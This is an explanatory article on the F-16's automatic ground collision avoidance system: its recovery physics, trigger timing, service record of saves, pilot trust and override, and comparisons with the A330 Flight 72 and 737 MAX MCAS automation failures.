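Let *V* be the speed, γ the dive angle and *n* the load factor, which is lift divided by weight and equals 5 in a 5 g pull. Part of the lift only balances gravity. The rest bends the flight path upwards with an acceleration of *g*(*n* − cos γ), so the dive angle shrinks at a rate of *g*(*n* − cos γ)/*V*. Meanwhile the aircraft descends at *V* sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the height lost for each small change in angle, and adding these up until the aircraft is level gives the total:

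height lost in the pull = (*V*²/*g*) ln((*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1))

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, or about 486 knots, in a 30-degree dive loses about 210 metres in a 5 g pull. Before it reaches 5 g, at the rates of the 1998 version, it takes half a second to roll through 90 degrees and another second to go from 1 g to 5 g. The aircraft is descending at 125 metres per second, so it loses a further 188 metres if the dive continues unchanged for those 1.5 seconds. The whole recovery needs nearly 400 metres, or about 1,300 feet. Each further second of delay adds 125 metres.

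The height needed to recover rises quickly as the dive gets steeper. At the same speed and with the same 1.5-second delay, a 60-degree dive requires about 1,075 metres and a vertical dive about 1,800.

One of the 1998 test runs provides a rough check of the formula. In the re-enactment of a pilot passing out, Auto GCAS took over at about 12,200 feet above sea level, and the aircraft bottomed out about 6,280 feet above the ground. If the ground was at about 2,300 feet, like the dry lake used earlier in the flight, the aircraft lost about 3,600 feet during the recovery. With that run's speed and dive angle, and the same 1.5-second delay, the formula gives almost exactly that figure. The agreement is partly luck, because the reported figures were rounded and the aircraft's speed varied, but it suggests that the simple model captures most of what happens.

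### Late enough for the pilot, early enough for the errors

In the 30-degree dive, the last chance to recover comes at 397 metres. Triggering the recovery earlier leaves a margin at the bottom of the pull-out, but makes it more likely that the pilot was about to recover anyway. The table uses the available time from the nuisance tests, which is the time left before that last chance.

| Available time at takeover | Height at takeover | Clearance at the lowest point, if all data are exact |
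|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 397 m | 0 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 429 m | 31 m |
| 0.8 seconds | 497 m | 100 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 585 m | 188 m |

The designers' range is 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, and the nuisance limit is 1.5 seconds. At 0.25 seconds, the clearance is 31 metres, so a map error of 9 metres would take up nearly a third of it. If the aircraft also achieved only 4.5 g instead of 5, it would need another 29 metres to pull out and would hit the ground.

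Other errors add to these. If the real dive angle were 32 degrees instead of 30, the recovery would need another 39 metres of height. Waiting one more software cycle would add about 10 metres. Over a 30-degree slope, a horizontal position error of 20 metres could mean that the ground is nearly 12 metres higher than expected. These sizes are only examples, apart from the map accuracy. A clearance of 100 metres could absorb nearly all of these errors at once. For the system to trigger late, the designers had to keep the errors in the terrain data, navigation and predicted pull-up small.

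The same arithmetic shows why warnings caused so much trouble. A warning system that allows for a 4 g pull and gives the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound at about 715 metres in this dive. That is roughly 2.5 seconds before the last chance for an automatic recovery, and far too early by the test pilots' standard.

An aircraft can lose even more height during a delay if something is actively steering it towards the ground. In the 1995 incident on the AFTI/F-16, a fault made an automated bombing system begin a 5 g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet and the aircraft bottomed out at 290. The pilot reacted half a second after Auto GCAS. An analysis of the flight data, quoted by Suplisson, found that this half-second delay would have taken the aircraft another 475 feet lower, to 185 feet below ground level. In the steady 30-degree dive, the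 aircraft loses only about 205 feet in the same delay.

### Why the manoeuvre is always the same

Auto GCAS chooses when to recover but always flies the same manoeuvre. A system could instead calculate the best escape for each situation, such as a turn around a peak rather than a climb over it. Suplisson developed such a method for transports, tankers and bombers. In simulations, it could trigger later, or use less control effort, than a system that chose among five preset manoeuvres.

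An optimal manoeuvre, however, is harder to verify than a fixed one. Engineers can test a fixed manoeuvre by flying it at different speeds, weights, bank angles and dive angles and measuring how closely the aircraft matches the predictor. Test pilots could use the Pilot Activated Recovery System to trigger the manoeuvre in a dive without terrain data. The path of an optimal manoeuvre also depends on the shape of the ground, so a new landscape can produce an escape that nobody has flown.

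The calculation could also fail. Software usually finds an optimal path by improving a first guess step by step, and it may settle on a poor answer or take too long. Auto GCAS has only a twelfth of a second per cycle. Suplisson warns that an optimal path may run arbitrarily close to the limits set for it. In 2016, Trombetta judged optimisation methods too slow for real-time use, while Suplisson pointed to flight tests on small drones as evidence that they were becoming practical. Faster computers would ease the time limit, but engineers would still have far more possible manoeuvres to verify.

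A fixed manoeuvre is also easier for the pilot to understand, so the pilot is less likely to resist it. Hobbs and Li list an understandable response among the features that make Auto GCAS safe, and give the simple roll and 5 g pull as their example.

Hobbs and Li state that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and no neural network, although Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* refers to "autonomous decision making algorithms". They call the system a "white box" because engineers wrote its rules and its model of the aircraft and can inspect both. They call the pilot it monitors a "black box".

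### Where the manoeuvre falls short

The fixed manoeuvre can only take the aircraft over an obstacle, not around it. Trombetta attributes the manoeuvre's success on the F-16 to the aircraft's high thrust for its weight. But even an F-16 can be too slow. At 120 metres per second (about 233 knots), a 2 g pull from a 30-degree dive takes about 185 metres, nearly as much as a 5 g pull at twice the speed. The aircraft must then climb with little speed in reserve. In this situation the 1998 version announced "Power! Power!" to prompt the pilot to open the throttle, which an unconscious pilot could not do.

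A valley that ends in high ground is especially dangerous for a slow aircraft. The aircraft might clear the first slope and then lack the speed to climb over the next. A turn could be the only way to avoid a crash, but Auto GCAS cannot command one.

A winding canyon can cause the opposite problem. Auto GCAS may take over unnecessarily because a wall blocks the straight-ahead pull-up, even though the pilot is about to follow a bend safely. The US Navy's terrain warning system reduces such false alarms by predicting two escapes: a roll to wings level with a 5 g pull, and a 5 g pull at the current bank angle. It warns the pilot only when terrain blocks both. The F-16's narrower scan for low flying also reduces the problem, but it provides less protection.

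The manoeuvre also depends on the accuracy of the terrain map and of the system's model of how the aircraft flies. The space shuttle survey of February 2000 cannot show buildings put up later, and it may miss a thin mast that stands between two of its elevation points. An aircraft that is damaged or out of control may not follow the predicted path.

These weaknesses seem to have played little part in past F-16 crashes. Griffin and colleagues state that flight tests showed Auto GCAS would have prevented every past F-16 crash into terrain with the landing gear up. Suplisson puts the share at 98 per cent, based on 48 test flights covering nine categories of accident. Both figures come from re-enacting known accidents, so they are weaker evidence of how the system would handle rare combinations of terrain and low speed that had not yet caused a crash.

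Transports and tankers climb so slowly that they might have to start a pull-up miles before a mountain, even when a turn begun much later could take them around it. Trombetta tested a system with several preset escape paths in a Learjet, using a digital map to simulate the terrain. The software waits until terrain blocks every path, then flies the one that would stay clear longest, with a time margin for safety. Trombetta concluded that three paths were enough if each included a climb. Gahan developed the idea further, with more flight tests, in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (2019). Each extra path adds verification work, but engineers can still fly every manoeuvre in advance and compare it with the prediction.

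## The service record from 2014 to 2026

By December 2026, Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported her figures on 2 December. They match the total on Lockheed Martin's website.

Other published totals are lower, mostly because they are older. *Point of Recovery*, an article in the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, reported four saves by May 2016. A later Lockheed Martin post, quoted by Defence Blog, gave nine aircraft and 10 pilots saved. An Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) article about the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, and dated the latest confirmed save to July 2020. Another AFRL page gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. By 2022 the Air Force's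 count was 12 F-16s saved, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

The reported number of F-16s saved therefore did not change between 2022 and the end of 2026. Either the fitted aircraft went about four years without a save, or officials stopped updating the total. The first ten saves came in less than six years. At that pace, the chance of no saves in four years would be about one in a thousand, so the true total is probably higher than 12.

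The system has saved more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats. The first four saves involved four pilots, and every total from nine aircraft onwards includes one more pilot than aircraft, so one of the fifth to ninth saves must have involved an aircraft with two people on board.

Some of the 13 pilots counted as saved might have survived a crash by ejecting. The 34 F-16 crashes into terrain that Edwards Air Force Base listed for 1992 to 2004 killed 24 people. At that ratio, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people.

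### The Arizona training flight, May 2016

The best-documented save is the student's dive over Arizona. On 5 May 2016, two F-16s from the Arizona Air National Guard's 152nd Fighter Squadron flew a practice dogfight. The student, call sign Ocho, came from an allied air force, and his instructor was Major Luke O'Sullivan. Kamlet (2016), in *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot*, writes that the two aircraft flew at each other head-on, passed, and then tried to outmanoeuvre each other. It was the student's first flight of this kind.

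The student selected full afterburner, banked and pulled more than 8 g. Most pilots lose their vision gradually before they pass out. Ocho usually did too, but he told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that this time he had no warning. The aircraft kept rolling to about 135 degrees of bank, more upside down than upright, and its nose dropped.

The Air Force later released the video from the head-up display. A press account quoted by Jaros (2016), in *In the Seat With AGCAS*, gives these readings:

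| Moment | Height | Displayed speed |
|---|---|---|
| Student passes out | 17,000 ft | not given |
| Instructor calls "2 recover!" | 12,320 ft | 587 knots |
| Second call, two seconds later | 10,800 ft | 613 knots |
| Third call and automatic recovery, just under two seconds later | 8,760 ft | 652 knots |

The aircraft fell more than 3,500 feet in the last four seconds. Kamlet gives its top speed as Mach 1.12, which is about 715 knots at that height. The displayed speed was lower because airspeed instruments measure air pressure, and the air is thinner higher up.

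O'Sullivan had tried to follow, but the student's aircraft pulled away and he lost sight of it. He told Kamlet that by the last call he was "basically just hoping that he recovers". Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull. Ocho woke to his instructor's shouts, saw the ground coming up, pulled back on the stick and closed the throttle. The incident lasted just under 30 seconds from loss of control to full recovery.

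The aircraft bottomed out about 3,000 feet above the ground, which Kamlet calls high for Auto GCAS. The system had allowed for an unconscious pilot and full afterburner throughout the recovery. As The Aviationist pointed out in 2016, Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle, so it has to base the recovery on whatever setting the pilot has left.

The earlier formula for height lost in a pull-up gives a rough estimate of the student's contribution. At 715 knots and 55 degrees nose down, a 5 g recovery with a 1.5-second delay needs about 6,100 feet. Starting from 8,760 feet, the aircraft would have bottomed out at about 2,700 feet above sea level. *Point of Recovery* describes a descent to just under 4,400 feet, so the student's pull and the reduced power may have saved about 1,700 feet. The ground was at roughly 1,400 feet, so the automatic recovery alone would have cleared it by about 1,300 feet,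 or by less if the afterburner had kept adding speed.

### How investigators recognise a save

Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. In Arizona, even the instructor watching from the air could not tell at first whether Auto GCAS or the student had pulled the aircraft out of its dive. O'Sullivan told *Airman* that they pieced it together after the flight from the head-up display recording, which showed that the student had lost consciousness and that the system had engaged.

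The case that Auto GCAS saved the pilot in Arizona is very strong, though nobody can rule out that he would have woken in time to recover on his own. When the system took over, the aircraft was about seven seconds from the ground at its rate of descent. (*Point of Recovery* gives less than four seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the recorded heights.) By the same rough formula, Ocho would have had about three seconds to wake up and begin a 7 g recovery. He remembered being confused for one second after waking. According to The Aviationist's 2025 article, pilots who lose consciousness are out for an average of 12 seconds and then take another 15 seconds to recover fully.

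A save is harder to judge when the pilot was conscious throughout, as in the first one. In November 2014, about two months after installation began, a pilot was diving steeply to fire the aircraft's gun at a ground target. Burns told Air Force Magazine that the system acted "at the very last possible second" and that the aircraft recovered slightly more than 500 feet above the ground. The pilot helped the recovery by pulling 7 g.

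The same article also gives the recovery height as 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than Auto GCAS alone would have achieved. The two heights cannot both be the lowest point. The pilot's extra 2 g also could not have gained 1,300 feet in an ordinary strafing dive, because at 500 knots and 45 degrees, pulling 7 g instead of 5 g saves only about 500 feet.

The figures are consistent if the recovery began at 1,680 feet. A 5 g recovery from a 30-degree dive at about that speed takes about 1,300 feet, which would have left the aircraft 380 feet above the ground. The pilot's harder pull could account for the remaining 120 of the 500 feet. Burns did not describe this sequence, but this reconstruction would make the event an ordinary late recovery very close to the ground.

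That pilot might have pulled up a moment later without help, but an alert pilot should have acted before the system did, because the designers set the trigger later than test pilots were willing to wait. Strafing also produces takeovers that are not saves. A pilot from the Air Force's 422nd test squadron told Jaros that the system will activate in slow, shallow attacks and in steep ones faster than 500 knots. Investigators therefore need to know what the pilot was doing as well as how low the aircraft came. The Air Force distinguishes "confirmed" saves from other activations, but the published accounts describe a judgement based on recordings and pilots' memories, with no fixed numerical test.

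The second save came less than two months after the first, during a training sortie over the Mediterranean. The pilot, who was flying with the 480th Fighter Squadron from Spangdahlem in Germany, wrote to AFRL afterwards that Auto GCAS had "worked as advertised and allowed me the honor to write this". Such testimony is persuasive because a pilot has little reason to admit to a near-fatal mistake that did not happen, although a pilot can still misjudge how much time was left.

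### Saves and the accident rate

The published save totals have the same weakness as the accident study that Colonel Mapes received in 2003. They do not give the hours flown by aircraft fitted with the system, or the number of those aircraft that still hit the ground. A proper comparison needs both figures, because it would divide ground collisions by flight hours for the same versions of the F-16 before and after installation.

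Yearly rates allow a rougher comparison. Based on Edwards Air Force Base's list, F-16s crashed into terrain about 2.6 times a year between 1992 and 2004. From November 2014 to July 2020, Auto GCAS made ten confirmed saves, or nearly 1.8 a year. The earlier fleet was larger, and by 2016 the Air Force had installed the system on only about 600 aircraft. The number of saves is therefore about what one would expect if Auto GCAS were preventing the kind of crashes that used to happen.

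That agreement makes it unlikely that most of the saves were false alarms. It cannot show precisely how much the system reduced the accident rate, because training and missions changed over the same years and pilots who know they have protection might take more risks. Some saves could therefore be from dives that would not have happened without the system. There is no sign that this was common, but a count of saves could not reveal it.

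*Point of Recovery* reports that in 2016 the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives, at least 14 aircraft and more than $530 million over the F-16's remaining service life. By 2022 it had counted 12 aircraft saved, and the F-16 still had many years of flying ahead. The forecast assumed that accidents would continue at past rates, so it now looks cautious. Its ratio of lives to aircraft is close to the ratio in the Edwards list, which suggests that the forecasters allowed for pilots who would have ejected.

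AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the ground collisions that kill F-16 pilots. That estimate came from re-enacting past accidents, so experience since 2014 is an independent but weak test of it. If the system had faced 12 real emergencies and succeeded in all of them, that would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that its success rate is at least 78 per cent. One failure in addition to the 12 saves would lower that figure to 68 per cent. Supporting the 98 per cent claim at the same confidence would require about 149 successes in a row, which would take more than 80 years at the pace of the first ten saves.

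The estimate may be right, but the service record is far too short to confirm it. The record is better evidence that the system works in real emergencies, including those caused by a pilot losing consciousness, becoming disoriented or concentrating on a target.

### Crashes that Auto GCAS did not prevent

A fatal crash counts as a failure of Auto GCAS only if the aircraft had the system, the system was active, and an automatic pull-up could still have cleared the ground. Otherwise the crash shows a gap in coverage, where coverage means the conditions in which both a working monitor and a working recovery function exist. Engineers need this distinction to decide whether to improve the algorithm or to install it on more aircraft and keep it running for more of each flight.

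Auto GCAS was built to prevent crashes like that of Matthew LaCourse, one of the two pilots who died in late 2014. An accident board found that he had lost sight of the lead aircraft in his formation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spatial Disorientation Led to Fatal F-16 Crash* reports that his manoeuvres during the intercept had stirred the fluid in his inner ears, which the brain uses to sense movement and direction.

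The pilot saved over the Mediterranean knew both of the men who died. He wrote that both crashes "may have been preventable if we had Auto-GCAS implemented earlier". It is less certain that the system would have prevented William Dubois's crash, because he was approaching to land and Auto GCAS would have gone into standby once he lowered the landing gear.

On 8 December 2020, Captain Durwood Jones of the Wisconsin Air National Guard died when his F-16 crashed at night in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The Air Force's accident board attributed the crash to spatial disorientation. Jones had been dealing with a loss of GPS data while flying in poor visibility.

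His unit flew the Block 30, an older version with analogue flight controls. Lockheed Martin had expected the Air Force to field Auto GCAS on the Guard's Block 30 aircraft during 2020. If Jones's aircraft had not yet been modified, he had only warnings to rely on. If it already had the system, the loss of GPS could have degraded the navigation data enough to put Auto GCAS into standby. In that case, a single fault would have both helped to disorient the pilot and removed his protection. Engineers call this a common cause, and it is a particular problem for run-time assurance because the safety monitor is supposed to work when other systems fail.

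Neither possibility contradicts Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, who said Auto GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions". The laboratory limited that claim to the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 aircraft.

On 4 April 2018, Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, lost consciousness from g-forces during a practice display in Nevada and died when his F-16 hit the ground. The team flies the Block 52, one of the newer versions of the aircraft. Automatic recovery is most clearly needed when a pilot is unconscious, but display teams deliberately fly close to the ground and to each other, where an automatic pull-up may come too late or endanger another pilot. The crash is evidence of a failed recovery only if the collision avoidance system was active, but it does show that newer F-16s were still being lost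 in ground collisions.

The list of pilots who died while the technology lacked funding is longer. Jaros, a retired F-16 pilot, names seven between 1998 and 2013 whom he believes Auto GCAS could have saved. In 2001 the 416th Flight Test Squadron, which later tested the production system, lost Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer in a crash into terrain. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, the squadron's commander in 2016, told Thuloweit that an automatic recovery could have saved them. These are opinions about individual accidents, but the 1998 test flights had already re-enacted crashes of the same types and recovered from them.

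### The F-22 and F-35

Two newer Air Force fighters have adopted automatic ground collision avoidance in different forms. The F-22 programme kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude, Burns told Air Force Magazine. This is simpler because the monitor does not need a terrain map. But no single altitude suits both plains and mountains, and pilots who want to fly below the preset altitude must do so without protection.

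The Air Force had credited the F-22's version with saving three aircraft by 2022, according to The Aviationist. These are in addition to the 12 F-16s, and the two counts should stay separate because the monitors work differently.

The F-35 received a full Auto GCAS in 2019, about five years earlier than the Air Force's 2015 plan had called for. Lockheed Martin and the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for its US and foreign users, had finished integration and flight tests in 2018. They intend the system to protect more than 3,200 aircraft, and the office estimates that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet.

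That forecast is low compared with the F-16's record. If each F-35 serves for 30 years, the forecast amounts to one prevented crash per 3,700 aircraft-years. The F-16 had 12 saves by 2022, on about 600 aircraft over eight years, or one per 400 aircraft-years. The forecasters may have expected F-35 pilots to lose track of the ground much less often, or they may have been cautious, as the Air Force was with the F-16. The 2022 total included no F-35 saves, which is unsurprising because the fleet had carried the system for only three years.

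Protection against mid-air collisions has spread more slowly, even though the Air Force had been losing an average of one F-16 a year to them. AFRL demonstrated a combined system in 2017 that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. The aircraft must continually exchange their positions and intentions to choose escapes that do not conflict, so each aircraft's monitor depends on equipment outside that aircraft. The data link used in the tests was unsuitable for operational use, but Burns said that the combined system was otherwise ready.

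### The US Navy and Israel

Skoog forecast in 2009 that the US Navy would account for about three quarters of the lives that automatic ground collision avoidance could save across the Navy and Air Force. Yet in 2025, the Navy's F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and its electronic warfare version, the EA-18G Growler, still relied on a terrain warning system that leaves the recovery to the pilot.

On 10 November 2025, the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division asked industry for software to make the recovery automatic. The Aviationist reports that the work involves redesigning the flight control computer and the digital map computer, which already runs the warning system. The F-16 also separates prediction from flight control.

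In its budget request for the 2026 fiscal year, the Navy called Auto GCAS a "significant safety improvement" and stated that the system might have averted several deadly F/A-18 accidents in the previous 20 years. The House of Representatives' version of the 2026 defence policy bill required the Navy to explain by March 2026 how it would acquire the system.

AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a news summary from the American aerospace engineers' society, likewise mentions "several fatal crashes" that the technology could have prevented. Neither statement names the crashes, so outsiders cannot check the claim against the accident reports. The claim is plausible for a fighter that flies low and turns hard, but "could have prevented" may cover both clear cases, such as a pilot unconscious high above flat ground, and doubtful ones,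 such as a fighter deep in a canyon.

The plans also cover the older F/A-18 Hornets of the US Marine Corps and the Royal Canadian Air Force, and Australia's Super Hornets and Growlers. According to AIAA, the programmes for these aircraft passed major milestones in November 2025. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that the Navy would begin installation.

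Foreign F-16s have also been slow to receive the system. In 2016 Jaros expected all nearly 3,000 F-16s then in service worldwide to have it soon, but Israel's contract came ten years later. Galaor announced the contract at the DefenseTech conference, and NEWSru.co.il put its value at tens of millions of dollars. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) identifies the buyer as Israel's Defence Ministry. Installation on the Israeli air force's F-16s is due to begin soon.

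## Pilot trust, override and harmful interventions

An F-16 pilot can switch Auto GCAS off, so every recorded save depended on the pilot leaving it on. Pilots who distrust the system may fly without its protection. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively.

### Who has the last word

In the design that the US and Swedish team settled on in 1998, the pilot could pull harder during a recovery or switch the system off with the paddle, but could not roll or yaw the aircraft. A disoriented pilot may roll the wrong way by instinct, and the lockout keeps that input from spoiling the recovery. A conscious pilot can still stop the recovery by deliberately squeezing the paddle. If the pilot is unconscious, the system completes the recovery without any input.

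The closing chevrons on the head-up display give the pilot a chance to avoid the takeover. As Shapiro describes it, the system prompts the pilot and takes over only if the pilot does nothing. A pilot who pulls up before the chevrons meet keeps control, because the predicted path then clears the ground.

An off switch seems to contradict the purpose of Auto GCAS because it lets the pilot, who is the complex function in this case, disable their own safety monitor. Few designers would let an uncertified autopilot do the same.

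The argument for the override is that the software can also be wrong, sometimes in ways it cannot detect. The map may show a ridge in the wrong place, or another aircraft may be directly overhead. A conscious pilot can often see the mistake. But a disoriented pilot may feel certain that a correct recovery is a mistake and cancel it. The override does no harm when the pilot is unconscious, and probably does little when the pilot is concentrating on a target and has not noticed the ground.

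Pilots also had to accept the system. Joseph Lyons, an AFRL psychologist, recalled in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots initially "did not really like" a technology that takes full control of the aircraft. Without an override, a wary pilot could still have left Auto GCAS off and lost its protection for the whole flight, rather than for one disputed recovery.

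### Three years of surveys and interviews

Lyons, Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, and their colleagues studied how squadron pilots' trust changed after the Air Force fielded Auto GCAS. They visited F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, including Air National Guard bases, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. They used an online survey to measure pilots' attitudes to the system and psychological traits that might affect trust.

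Ho, Sadler and colleagues used loosely scripted interviews for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). They asked pilots how they had formed their opinions of the system, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard and whether it had changed the way they flew. They then grouped the answers into themes that emerged from them, a method called grounded theory.

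Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarised three years of results from about 500 F-16 pilots:

| Year | Surveys | Interviews | Pilots who had experienced an activation | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | very high and universal |

In the first year, many pilots knew little about Auto GCAS and were confused about what it did. Early errors added to the confusion, and pilots' reactions depended largely on whether anyone could explain the cause. Some units flew with the system off, or turned it off for formation flights. The designers had required that it not interfere with close formation flying, but these units evidently did not rely on that.

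Pilots already had several reasons to trust the system. They respected the test community that had approved it, and they liked the chevrons for making takeovers predictable. News of an early save also raised trust. The survey linked trust to perceived benefits, to performance and to a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that automation either works flawlessly or is useless.

*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, 2017) analysed answers from 142 F-16 pilots soon after Auto GCAS was fielded. The model predicts that people use a technology when they find it useful and easy to use, and Richardson found that it could describe how pilots accepted Auto GCAS. This supports the link between trust and perceived benefits, but the evidence is probably not independent of Lyons's first survey, which had the same sample size and timing.

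Lyons calls the video of the student's recovery over Arizona the tipping point in the second year. By the third year the video was "kind of legendary", and a later save, with both a student and an instructor, had removed most remaining doubts. Training also helped, as instructors had pilots trigger the Pilot Activated Recovery System themselves to feel the manoeuvre without diving at the ground.

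A new kind of nuisance activation began to worry pilots in the second year, and engineers were still preparing a fix in the third, but trust rose anyway. Lyons explains that pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had "directability", or control over what the system did. Hobbs and Li quote an earlier remark that one mistake would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. That therefore looks too pessimistic for minor faults, though a takeover that injured someone would test pilots' trust much more severely.

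### What reported trust cannot show

Two thirds of the pilots in the third year had never experienced an activation, yet almost all the pilots trusted Auto GCAS. Their trust may well have been justified, but most of those who had never experienced an activation must have based it on stories, videos, training and the system's reputation.

The test pilots Lyons and colleagues interviewed at Edwards had much more direct experience. They too valued the chevrons and the system's reliability, and they liked the wings-level pull-up because it matched their training. The two groups agreed on what makes pilots trust the system, although the Edwards pilots belonged to the community that had tested it.

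The rise over three years is also hard to attribute to one cause. During that time, saves became better known, training improved, engineers corrected faults and more pilots experienced activations, and there was no comparison group of pilots without these changes. The number of survey responses also fell by 46 per cent. If sceptical pilots were less likely to reply in later years, the survey would exaggerate the rise. But the interviews were consistent with the survey, so lost responses are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

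A pilot can also trust a system too much. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches how well the system works. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the engineers behind Auto GCAS and concluded that their design and testing encouraged calibrated trust. Because the study covers the developers' approach before fielding, it cannot establish how squadron pilots behaved years later.

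The chevrons help a pilot anticipate a takeover, but they also show how close the aircraft is to its last chance to recover. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use this information to take greater risks. By the third year of the field study, pilots were using the chevrons in strafing training and operations. The chevrons could make attacks safer by giving pilots a clear cue to pull up, or they could encourage pilots to continue an attack for longer. Researchers could help settle the question by using flight recordings to compare how low pilots pulled out before and after they had the system. The recordings could also show how often pilots switched it off.

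### Qantas Flight 72

No Auto GCAS takeover is publicly known to have caused a crash. On two airliners, automatic interventions went wrong because the systems acted on false data.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, whose flight control computers can push the nose down to prevent a stall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large, so the computers need an accurate measurement of that angle.

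Three separate units measured the angle of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the flight control computers combined the readings. They normally averaged those from the first two units. If either of these differed greatly from the other readings, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single false spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through as the computers returned to live data.

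The failure unfolded over less than five minutes:

1. At 12:40:26 local time, the first unit began to produce false spikes in all its measurements. It was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, so that an altitude, for example, could arrive marked as an angle of attack. The unit marked the false angles as valid.
2. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. The crew received a stream of stall and overspeed warnings, most of them spurious, but no message that pointed to a problem with the flight controls.
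3. At 12:42:27, two spikes with the critical spacing defeated the filter. The computers responded to the false angle by pitching the aircraft down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.
4. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and descended 150 feet. It lost 690 feet in all before the captain could begin climbing back to 37,000.
5. At 12:45:08 the computers commanded a second, milder pitch-down. The captain's input again had no effect for at least two seconds.

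The first command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

The ATSB never found out what triggered the fault in the measuring unit. It judged that the flaw in the filter was very unlikely to have caused anything worse, and classed the event as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". It was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, a rate the ATSB considered acceptable for a failure of that severity. Because this rate was based on a single event, the true rate could plausibly have been nearly five times higher. Airbus redesigned the filter.

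### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that pushes the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX down at high angles of attack by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610* describes it as an electronic fix that makes the aircraft behave like early 737s near a stall. The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one at a time.

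In October 2018, mechanics fitted a faulty sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the aircraft repeatedly trimmed nose-down until the crew cut power to the electric trim motor, and it reached Jakarta safely. The crew's defect report was incomplete, according to the accident summary *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, and nobody corrected the fault.

A new crew flew the aircraft on the morning of 29 October as Lion Air Flight 610. The faulty sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the other. Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to trim the nose down. They could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they released them. This happened more than 20 times. The crew eventually lost control, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

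Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, but activations could repeat, so this limit did not cap the total movement. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing designed MCAS to disable this cutout while it was operating.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air Flight 610 crash in October 2019. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists the report's nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, as FAA guidance allowed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. The investigators found that the assumption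 about pilots, combined with the repeated activations, was inconsistent with Boeing's classification of the hazard as only "major".

AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) summarises the finding that the pilots had also not been told how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the system. They were dealing with other warnings caused by the same sensor and had to work out what was moving the stabiliser while it was still moving.

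Knowing about the override did not always enable pilots to save the aircraft. In March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Boeing had already issued instructions for the override, and Ethiopia's preliminary accident report describes the crew cutting off the electric trim. The first officer then found that trimming by hand was not working. Later, with the electric trim active again, another automatic command pushed the nose down and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

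Boeing then changed MCAS to activate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree. The revised software acts once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column.

### A fallback as a source of danger

The table compares the original MCAS with the A330's protection on Flight 72 and with Auto GCAS:

| | Auto GCAS | A330 protection | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
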